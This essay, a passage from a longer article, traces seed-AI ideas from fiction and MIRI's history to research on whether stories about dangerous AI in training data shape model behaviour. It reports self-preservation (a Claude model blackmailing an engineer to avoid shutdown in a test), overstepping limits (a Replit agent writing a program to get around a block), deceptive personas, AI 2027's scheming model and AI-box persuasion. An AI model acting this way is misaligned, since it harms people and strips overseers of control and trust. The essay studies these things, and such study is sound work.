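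Egan's moral objection is stronger than his technical one. Most stories about seed AI are about what the machine will do to us, and hardly any deal with what we would have to do to a great many half-finished minds along the way. But the plot undermines Dehghani's maze argument. Within about two years, Cliff's fast processor produces creatures as intelligent as chimpanzees, while she is still teaching robots to play with blocks. Real AI has also come further through sheer computing power than she would have expected. None of this proves Cliff right, because Egan decided how well the processor would work.

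Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) satirizes transhumanists directly. A rich man named Churchland says he has been invited to fund the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which plans to build an AI with such "exquisite powers" of self-analysis that it can design its own successor, and so on up to something like a god. *Greg Egan's 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists* quotes the passage, along with another character's scheme for automatically shortening Proust so that busy people can feel "just as Prousty" in two hours as in eight. A LessWrong post, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, identifies the novel's website "Overpowering Falsehood dot com" as a stand-in for the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky had their debate. The post notes the irony that Yudkowsky greatly admired Egan and had said that *Diaspora*, another of Egan's novels,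 affected his entire train of thought about the singularity.

The satire is about people more than machines. The post's author thinks readers are supposed to contrast Caplan, a transhumanist who wants to live forever, with Martin, a father who wants to see his son brought up well. Egan suggests that donors should be suspicious of a promise that godlike help is just one donation away. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that self-improvement fails, because a foolish person can believe something true, and a project Egan invented is no better evidence than Sable. Egan returned to the subject in "Death and the Gorgon". In *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, a member of the subculture the story mocks disputes parts of the satire but agrees that the subculture deserves it, and recognises the complaints about hubris and deception from experience.

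### What a story can add

The best case for fiction is that it forces a writer to work out details that an abstract argument can leave vague. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* recommends Stross's novel for this reason. It argues that many people who expect a slow takeoff picture only the early part, when humans still understand what is going on, and that few have a concrete idea of how the dangerous period could end. Stross had to follow his characters through the whole century, so he had to decide what they would eat, who would own the planets and what would happen to people who refused to change.

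Pulver's notes show the same discipline on a smaller scale. He dropped a sect that turned its members into enormous dragon-shaped spaceships because he couldn't work out how they would pay for the ships. He also dropped smugglers who would beam illegal copies of minds from Earth by radio, since there probably weren't enough customers. A philosopher who only needs an example of a strange future can ignore such questions. When Pulver asked them about copied minds, he arrived at a quite plausible scenario. Settlers around the outer planets are short of labour, so their economy comes to depend on copies that officially don't exist, much as some economies depend on illegal migrants. A ban would be hard to enforce there, although nobody has built a superintelligence or wants one.

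A writer who works out the details can still pick the wrong ones, which is a reason to use fiction alongside other methods. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* places fiction at one end of a range that also includes expert studies and exercises in which people from different fields explore a future together. In a message that Willison posted in May 2023, the computer scientist Donald Knuth pointed out a large gap in the fiction. Novelists had described life after the singularity for decades, he wrote, but as far as he knew, none had realised that it would be preceded by a world in which millions of people talk freely, at almost no cost, to machines that are perhaps 0.01% intelligent.

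At least one writer, Murray Leinster, was about right in imagining a machine that was cheap, eager and not very wise. In his short story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), most homes have a machine called a logic, which plays shows, makes calls and answers questions. A small manufacturing fault makes one of them, Joe, want to be more helpful, and soon every logic in town is telling people how to rob a bank or get away with murder. But Leinster also needed an ending, so a repairman finds Joe, unplugs him and puts him in the cellar.

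## How these ideas entered the debate about real AI risk

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it wants the world to stop developing AI. MIRI says on its history page that its view changed during its first three years.

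The institute grew out of the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky had announced his design for a seed AI in 1998. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) describes reading the list's archive and being surprised at how much of today's argument about AI and existential risk was already there in 1996.

### An institute to build a seed AI

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky sent the list the first full version of *The Plan to Singularity*, which called for an institute of this kind. He thought a seed AI would take more than a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. He expected it to need a tremendous amount of brilliant, original programming, more than a single project could supply. He therefore proposed that volunteers write the core as open-source software, as they had written Linux. An AI industry would grow up around it, selling AI as an unobtrusive assistant that helped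 programmers find bugs and made software cheaper. He was right about the market, since coding became one of the first large commercial uses of AI.

In the plan, Yudkowsky treated governments mainly as an obstacle. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose AI regulation, or to evade it if they lost, and thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

Within nine months he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, because he now thought a small private team could do the job. The institute began accepting tax-deductible donations in April 2001. In its announcement, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it described its long-term purpose as "designing, developing, and teaching" the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. That July it started work on Flare, a programming language meant for the project, but it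 cancelled the language in 2003.

### The turn towards safety

The founders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral, according to its chief executive's strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Yet the institute described its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The two accounts are compatible because Yudkowsky at first treated friendliness as a fallback in case superintelligence didn't bring morality with it.

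Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up his original plan in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realising what his 1997 designs would have done, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything. He had no code ready to run, but this didn't comfort him, because he had intended to write and run it. He decided that he had to say "I'm not ready", even though he thought people trying to build AGI would lose a lot of status among their peers by saying so. He also concluded that being the most careful team in a race isn't enough, because that team can still make a fatal mistake.

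Shane Legg objected in the comments. He thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on doing so first was unlikely to win. Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, which set out to build AGI. AI companies still argue that it's better for careful people to be at the front than to leave it to others, and this exchange is an early version of that argument.

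In 2002 Yudkowsky also tried to test Vinge's claim that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers, who played gatekeepers determined not to release it. The gatekeepers let him out in both games that year and in another in 2005. He later reported playing two more games and losing both. The results suggest that some people are easier to persuade than they expect, but he has kept the conversations private, so outsiders can't learn how he persuaded the gatekeepers.

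Seed AI gradually disappeared from the institute's stated purpose. In 2007 the institute aimed to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI. From 2010 it aimed to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI. In 2013, the year it became MIRI, it dropped any mention of self-improvement and aimed to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. It still reserved the right to build such a machine itself "as necessary".

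### From a small institute to a best-seller

The institute spent much of 2006 to 2012 finding an audience. It ran an annual Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning led to LessWrong. The investor Peter Thiel became an important donor.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. One of his objections was that an advanced AI might be a tool, like a map program that shows you the best route but lets you do the driving. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. Karnofsky later took AI risk much more seriously and led Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became one of the field's main funders. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) puts the foundation's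 grants for AI risk research at about $413 million between 2012 and 2024.

The idea of seed AI reached a much larger public in 2014 through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In describing the book, the publisher asked whether people could build a seed AI in a way that would let us survive the resulting intelligence explosion. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book curious and dense, but it was a *New York Times* best-seller. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Like Legg, Musk took the danger seriously and also helped start a company that was trying to build the technology, co-founding OpenAI in 2015.

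ChatGPT had a greater effect on the debate than any book. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum that year by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI admitted that at the beginning of the year it would not have predicted this level of interest. It made policy and public communication its priorities and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, the kind of restriction its founder had once planned to evade.

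### What survived when AI came to be trained

By then, few people expected a small team to write a seed AI by hand. Companies were training models on enormous amounts of text, and descriptions of the danger changed accordingly.

| Part of the picture | The institute's version, about 2000 | The usual version, about 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How people make the AI | They design and write its code | They train it, without fully understanding the result |
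| Who makes it | A small private team | A large company with huge data centres |
| Starting point | A program less intelligent than a human | A model that already does expert work |
| How it improves | It rewrites its own code | It does the research that produces its successor |
| Where its goals come from | Its designers choose them | Training instils them, perhaps not as intended |
| Speed | Sudden, past a threshold | Still fast, from months to a few years |
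| Stakes | The first superintelligence decides the future | The same |

The debate about real AI risk dropped most of the engineering behind seed AI but kept most of the predicted consequences. This is a reason to be a little suspicious of those predictions, because Yudkowsky based his forecast of a sudden jump largely on a program's ability to read and redesign itself, which today's models can't do. Anyone who still expects the jump needs a different argument for it, such as the speed at which thousands of AI systems could do research.

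The worry grew once programmers no longer wrote a machine's goals themselves, because they could at least read goals they had written. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow their AIs instead of crafting them, and so can't choose what goals the AIs end up with. They are right about the method, but how badly the results will turn out is an empirical question.

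Training also made the danger easier to regulate, because inspectors can look for the chips. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs. He had been wrong about what AI would require, and he now most wanted governments to control the hardware he had once thought insufficient. MIRI conceded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. They now found it plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

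### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published online in April 2025, was the most detailed attempt to supply the new argument for speed. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and Scott Alexander. They describe, month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents to do AI research. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, and its research goes about four times as fast as it would without AI. By that autumn it is making a year's progress every week. China has by then stolen one of the earlier models.

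Researchers then find signs that the newest model is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one of the story's two endings, the company carries on for fear of losing to China, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control, though a small group of people then holds enormous power. The authors said the second ending was not a recommendation.

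AI 2027 describes a seed AI spread across a data centre and divided into generations. Like any detailed story, it is unlikely to be right on every point. Unlike most novels, though, it drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, and its authors published their estimates separately so that others could challenge them.

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the timeline model behind AI 2027. AI 2027 measures progress by the length of task an AI can complete, and in one version of its forecast, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings take 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. AI therefore becomes able to do tasks of any length within about four years, almost regardless of how capable it is at the start. The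 same thing happens in the toy equation when p is above 1. The forecasters corrected parts of the model and later replaced it.

The criticism casts more doubt on the scenario's dates than on its events. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before. That measures something slightly different, but it doesn't suggest that the 50% figure was too high.

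It also reached people in government. JD Vance, the US vice president, told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read it.

### Apocalypse and hope

Scholars of religion noticed the pattern long before *AI 2027*. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a corrupt or limited world and expect a better one to replace it soon. They also expect to enter the new world in purified bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil means living as software or in machines. Geraci argued that the resemblance was more than a coincidence of style, because promises of salvation helped roboticists win prestige, public attention and possibly funding.

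The comparison fits Moravec very well. It fits Good less well, since he offered a short argument about machine design and no promise of a new body. It can also be made to fit almost anyone. Yudkowsky went from expecting something close to heaven to expecting extinction, and an apocalypse can include either. Since the comparison fits opposite predictions, it helps explain why people find them gripping, but we can't use it to decide which of them is mistaken.

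The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and people concerned with superintelligence. *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) draws on that work to describe how they live with hope and dread about the same future. Singler has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible and didn't help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and some readers reported distress. Singler compared the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible stakes are infinite.

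Observing people gives better evidence of religious feeling than comparing books does. But those who join such groups, or write about their fears online, are unlikely to be typical of everyone who worries about AI. Their distress also doesn't show that they are wrong, since many people have been distressed by the threat of nuclear war, which is real.

### Transhumanist ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of a perfected posthuman future, and that this vision descends from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, this vision drives the race to build AGI, and both those who build AGI and those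 who worry about it present themselves as humanity's protectors while AI already harms people, particularly those with the least power. They want engineers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes instead of AGI.

Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* begins with a racist message about intelligence that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. He apologised for it in 2023, though Grba complains that he did not withdraw its central claim.

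The history of the institutions supports them too. The Singularity Institute began by trying to build the kind of machine it now warns against, and the same ideas led Legg and Musk to start AI companies. The connection to transhumanism also continues today. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares think that people at their present level of ability shouldn't try to make superintelligence safe. They would rather improve human minds first, perhaps by uploading, and leave the problem to those smarter people. In 2000 Yudkowsky had chosen to work on AI instead of human enhancement because he thought AI would be easier.

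The weak point is inferring people's errors from their intellectual origins. Bostrom's own *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces the movement to rational humanism, with Newton and Kant among the influences. An argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether its intellectual ancestors include Kant or eugenicists. The bundle also includes people who disagree about the most important practical question. MIRI wants to halt AI, while some companies are racing to build it, and grouping them together makes it hard to explain what either will do next. Some of the most influential warnings have also come from outside the bundle. MIRI thinks that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both made their names in neural-network research, seemed pivotal in 2023.

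The claim that worry about extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public attention, but the experiments didn't cover money or politicians' time, which are more limited.

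### Fiction and dubious research

Grba, an artist and researcher, thinks that science fiction and speculation about AI reinforce each other. Novels give engineers ideas and ambitions, and the engineers' claims become material for new films and novels. The danger is that an idea becomes familiar and attractive whether or not it is valid, and crowds out alternatives. Grba adds that companies and academics can attach almost any claim to vague terms such as "superintelligence".

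Grba's evidence for the exchange between science fiction and AI research is mostly a list of admired novelists and some college courses that use science fiction to teach AI. The courses show that teachers think students like the stories, but they don't show that the stories distort research. The early history of seed AI is stronger evidence. Yudkowsky took the word "Power" from a novel, and *Accelerando* and *Zendegi* have characters based on people like him.

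Grba objects that software built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This doesn't answer Bostrom, who claims only that such software would have instrumental reasons to acquire resources. Grba's stronger point is that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check forecasts of it against similar cases. But that is as much a reason to doubt confident forecasts of safety as confident forecasts of disaster.

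Grba also borrows a useful test from another critic, which is to replace the word "superintelligence" with "magic" and see whether the meaning changes. Yudkowsky's prediction that a machine in a basement laboratory would master nanotechnology in days does badly on this test. *AI 2027* does better, at least in its early chapters, because it gives specific numbers of AI copies and rates of research, which can turn out to be wrong.

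### Does it matter where an idea came from?

An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. The physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, in 1932. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, and nobody could have refuted him by pointing to the novel.

The main arguments about AI also have a long history outside fiction. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) is a timeline of new ideas about catastrophic AI risk up to 1993. John von Neumann argued in 1949 that above a certain level of complexity, machines could build machines more complex than themselves, in a process that might become "explosive". Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and at some stage take control. Good wrote in 1959, before his better-known paper, that the important thing would be to give such machines the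 aim of serving humans. In 1970 he considered the suggestion that people could just switch the machine off, and replied that it might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

Four of the timeline's thirteen entries lead with a play or a story, and two of these cover ideas that are now central to the debate about AI risk. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines built to guard people from harm take over every part of their lives and lobotomise those who resist. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a self-improving program fakes its own death to gain strength in secret. Bostrom later called this sort of deception a treacherous turn. A reader complained that the timeline left out sceptics, so it can't show how well these ideas stood up to criticism.

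The origins of these ideas affect how much expert agreement counts as evidence. If fifty experts fear AI because each examined the arguments separately, their agreement is strong evidence, but it is much weaker evidence if their fear comes from a novel they all read as teenagers. Examining the arguments themselves, as the critics of *AI 2027* did, avoids this problem.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, the philosopher and computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) defends the field by arguing that critics often attack the plots of films instead of the theories. Almost every serious author on the subject rejects the idea that machines will spontaneously come to hate us, and fears their indifference instead. Eden's example is the sea mink, which people hunted to extinction for its fur without wanting to exterminate it.

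The distinction is important, but Eden draws it too sharply. Fiction also depicts indifference to what people really want, as with Williamson's machines, which bear nobody any ill will. Eden also thought we could safely ignore the possibility that machines will develop human traits spontaneously. That was reasonable in 2016, but today's models learn from human writing and can pick up human traits from it, including unpleasant ones.

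Opponents of these ideas have also used their likeness to fiction to avoid the argument. They mock the singularity as the "rapture of the nerds", a phrase that is also the title of a comic novel by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross. Eden reports that an American think tank called Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". People who dismiss a risk because it sounds like a film are basing their beliefs on films just as much as people who accept it for that reason.

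### Does fiction change what people believe about AI?

For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK about four hopeful and four fearful ideas of what AI might do. Ideas about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey shows that these ideas are widespread and mostly worrying, but people could have got them from the news as easily as from novels.

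Studies comparing what people have watched with their attitudes to robots and autonomous weapons have had mixed results. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of such films just before asking their opinion strengthened this effect among those who knew the genre well. But when S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2016) surveyed 379 older adults, those who recalled more robots from films and other media were less anxious about robots. Neither result shows what the films caused, since people choose what to watch.

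Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning what people read. Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) had 75 visitors meet a humanlike robot after reading a science fiction story, an ordinary leaflet about the robot or nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the others did. A single story can therefore make a strange machine more acceptable, whereas people who blame fiction for exaggerated fears would expect the opposite. However, the sample was small, the story was friendly, and someone can feel at ease with a robot and still believe that AI might kill everyone.

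None of these studies compared people who had just read about a runaway superintelligence with people who hadn't, or followed them for months to see whether any effect lasted. They therefore can't show how much of today's worry about AI comes from fiction. The evidence about experts is weaker still. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard (2023) interviewed twenty AI researchers about what they read and how it had influenced them. Such interviews can show that researchers remember being inspired by a novel, but not whether they would believe anything different if they had never read it.

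## Stories about dangerous AI as training data

Novels and films about dangerous AI end up in the text that companies use to train language models. During pretraining, a model learns to continue a piece of text the way its author might have, so it will continue a ghost story by writing about a ghost. Later training turns the model into an assistant, but it still works by continuing text, and that text now begins with something like "You are an AI". In many stories, an AI fights back when it learns that someone is about to switch it off, so a model told that it is an AI may do the same.

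A model can learn to play a character from statements about it, without seeing examples of its behavior. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German.

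*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) suggests that writing about misaligned AI (AI that pursues things its makers don't want) might help to produce it. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had earlier proved theorems about why ideal planners seek power, posted it in March 2025 under the name TurnTrout. The idea is now called self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner told *Transformer* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour of real models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions.

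The third explanation looks correct in at least one case. While Anthropic was training Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because its training data included transcripts of that research. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

In most cases it is much harder to tell whether stories caused a model's behaviour. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made Omohundro's point that avoiding being switched off helps with almost any goal. If that is right, a model could try to avoid being switched off without having seen any stories about it. To find out whether the text itself matters, somebody has to train similar models on different text.

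### Do such texts change behaviour at all?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Models of this size are small by current standards, so the team could train several from scratch. Each model first learned from 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary web text and then from 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

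The researchers left this text unchanged for one model and removed most of the text about AI for another. For two more, they added documents that other AI models had written, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, and in the other it behaves badly. The documents include research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and summaries of film plots.

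The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions based on texts about AI safety. One came from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI has to design its successor and plans to make that successor loyal to itself. In the question, the model is in the same position and must choose between making the successor follow the developers' goals and secretly preserving its own goals.

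About two thirds of the questions came from articles, podcasts and essays, and the added documents describe similar situations. The rest came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The models in the last column have had further training as assistants and are prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
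|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

So text about AI changes how a model answers. The good examples had by far the larger effect when the researchers spread them through training, and this effect carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples changed the results by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions.

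Random guessing would score 50%, so the six-point rise took the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it, which is far from making it consistently misaligned. The effect was larger when the text was added at the end of training. In those runs, half of the last billion tokens described AI behaving badly, and the model chose the misaligned answer about three times in four. This took less than a tenth as much added text as spreading it throughout training, so timing and concentration seem to matter more than quantity.

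A weakness of the test is that picking between two written answers is very different from acting. These models were too small to carry out a deception, and Tice and colleagues describe their results as measuring inclinations. They also trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In an invented scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. In May 2026 the company wrote on X that it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Ars Technica described that text as fiction in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to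 act “evil”* (2026).

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful technical account. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but the blackmail test made the model an agent with tools and a goal. The researchers think that the model had learned little about how to behave in that position, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. They say it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

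They had considered whether later training was accidentally rewarding bad behaviour. But when they ran a smaller version of that training, misbehaviour went down slightly, which suggests that the misbehaviour was there before it. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This makes sense if safety training had shaped a character called Claude and left other AI characters more or less as pretraining made them.

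Neither finding shows that the other characters came from science fiction. They could have come from news reports, essays about AI risk, or stories about ambitious humans. Nobody has trained a version of Claude without science fiction to test whether it still blackmails people.

As part of its remedy, Anthropic had a pretrained model write new stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. About 12,000 of the stories were meant to show good "mental health", with an AI that sets boundaries, copes with its own mistakes and stays calm in difficult conversations. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, adding them to other documents about the constitution reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. With a larger set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate of an experimental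 model fell from 65% to 19%.

This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence about what caused the problem, because stories could correct behaviour that the model learned from something else. A remedy without stories also worked. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of conversation in which the AI gives a user thoughtful advice about an ethical dilemma, and the model's average misbehaviour on three related tests fell from 22% to about 1%.

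According to the shorter public version of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning it never blackmailed anyone. Anthropic had changed several parts of its training by then, so the stories can explain only part of the improvement. A perfect score also doesn't rule out misbehaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero after training on scenarios much like the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

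### Does the effect last?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected later training to remove most of the effect. It gave this view in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a 2025 reply to readers who had complained that publishing the scenario might help bring it about. The reply came before Tice and colleagues and Anthropic published the training experiments described above.

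AI Futures Project points out that Claude behaves mostly like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator, even though its training data is full of stories about such machines. Claude even seems to share its makers' interest in altruism and animal rights, which is uncommon in internet text and rarer still among fictional robots. AI Futures Project also cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat. The model cheated more, but every kind of further training aimed at its behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

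Tice and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen. After identical further training, the model with the good examples gave 9% misaligned answers and the unchanged model gave 34%. They then trained the models on a large amount of code and multiple-choice questions to see whether the old behaviour would come back, and it mostly didn't.

But the results for the bad examples fit AI Futures Project's view quite well. After further training, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining did better than the unchanged model, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The bad examples left the model worse off only when they were added late, whereas stories from the internet are scattered throughout a model's training data.

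The further training in this experiment was simpler than what leading companies use. It had no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about users asking for harmful or toxic material, not about AIs seeking power. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a model closer to a commercial one. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, one on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems, partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents.

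The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though their scores were closer together than in the original experiment. The versions trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of seven other chat tests. The version trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's well-being, and the version trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

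Surprisingly, on every chat test, the model behaved at least as well after training on either set of documents as it did without them. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about the subject may help a model distinguish good behaviour from bad, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. It also acknowledges that its 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that such documents could make a model better at recognising tests rather than better behaved.

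Anthropic found that its improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which its documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter, and another on text about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then gave both models 8,192 worked examples in which the two rules lead to the same choice. When the rules later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

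The researchers then repeated this after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the opposite rule. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. These few contrary examples undid most of the effect of training on 190 million tokens. Yet the first model still talked about the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so chatting with it would not have revealed the change.

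The experiment used a single artificial task that had nothing to do with stories or villains. But if its result applies more widely, training on stories about Skynet is less dangerous than some people fear, and kinder stories would do less to make AI safe than others hope. Companies probably train their models on some tasks that reward cheating, and a few of those could outweigh a large number of good examples.

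The experiment also weakens one of AI Futures Project's arguments. The group expected later training to shape AI values more as its share of total computing grew, though it admitted knowing of no formal argument for this. In the experiment with the ships, a tiny share of the training was enough. AI Futures Project may therefore be right about later training, but for a reason that has little to do with computing.

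Its other main claim is that models learn bad behaviour directly from being trained to succeed. It describes an agent at the software company Replit that people had told not to edit a certain file. When they blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit themselves. Stories about dangerous AI aren't needed to explain this behaviour or the reward-seeking that reinforcement learning produced in versions of o3.

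The claim seems right for the failures we see most often. But a commenter replied that AIs may still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that later training didn't cover. Anthropic explained the blackmail in much the same way. If so, the effect would be small in everyday use and larger in rare, strange situations, including some that people worry about most.

### Do stories about seed AI matter in particular?

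None of these experiments separates fiction about dangerous AI from non-fiction about it. Tice and colleagues mixed science fiction passages with research papers and news articles in their bad examples, all of them invented, and reported only the combined effect. Their filter for removing text about AI also caught both kinds. It dropped any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, any that mentioned OpenAI or MIRI, and any that used a word like "robot" alongside one like "dangerous". One of the discarded documents was a news report about a meeting on military ethics, illustrated with a robot that looks for land mines.

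A side experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing fiction. The researchers added a kind AI character to out-of-copyright novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. They also tried nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both sets worked much less well than the documents in the main experiment.

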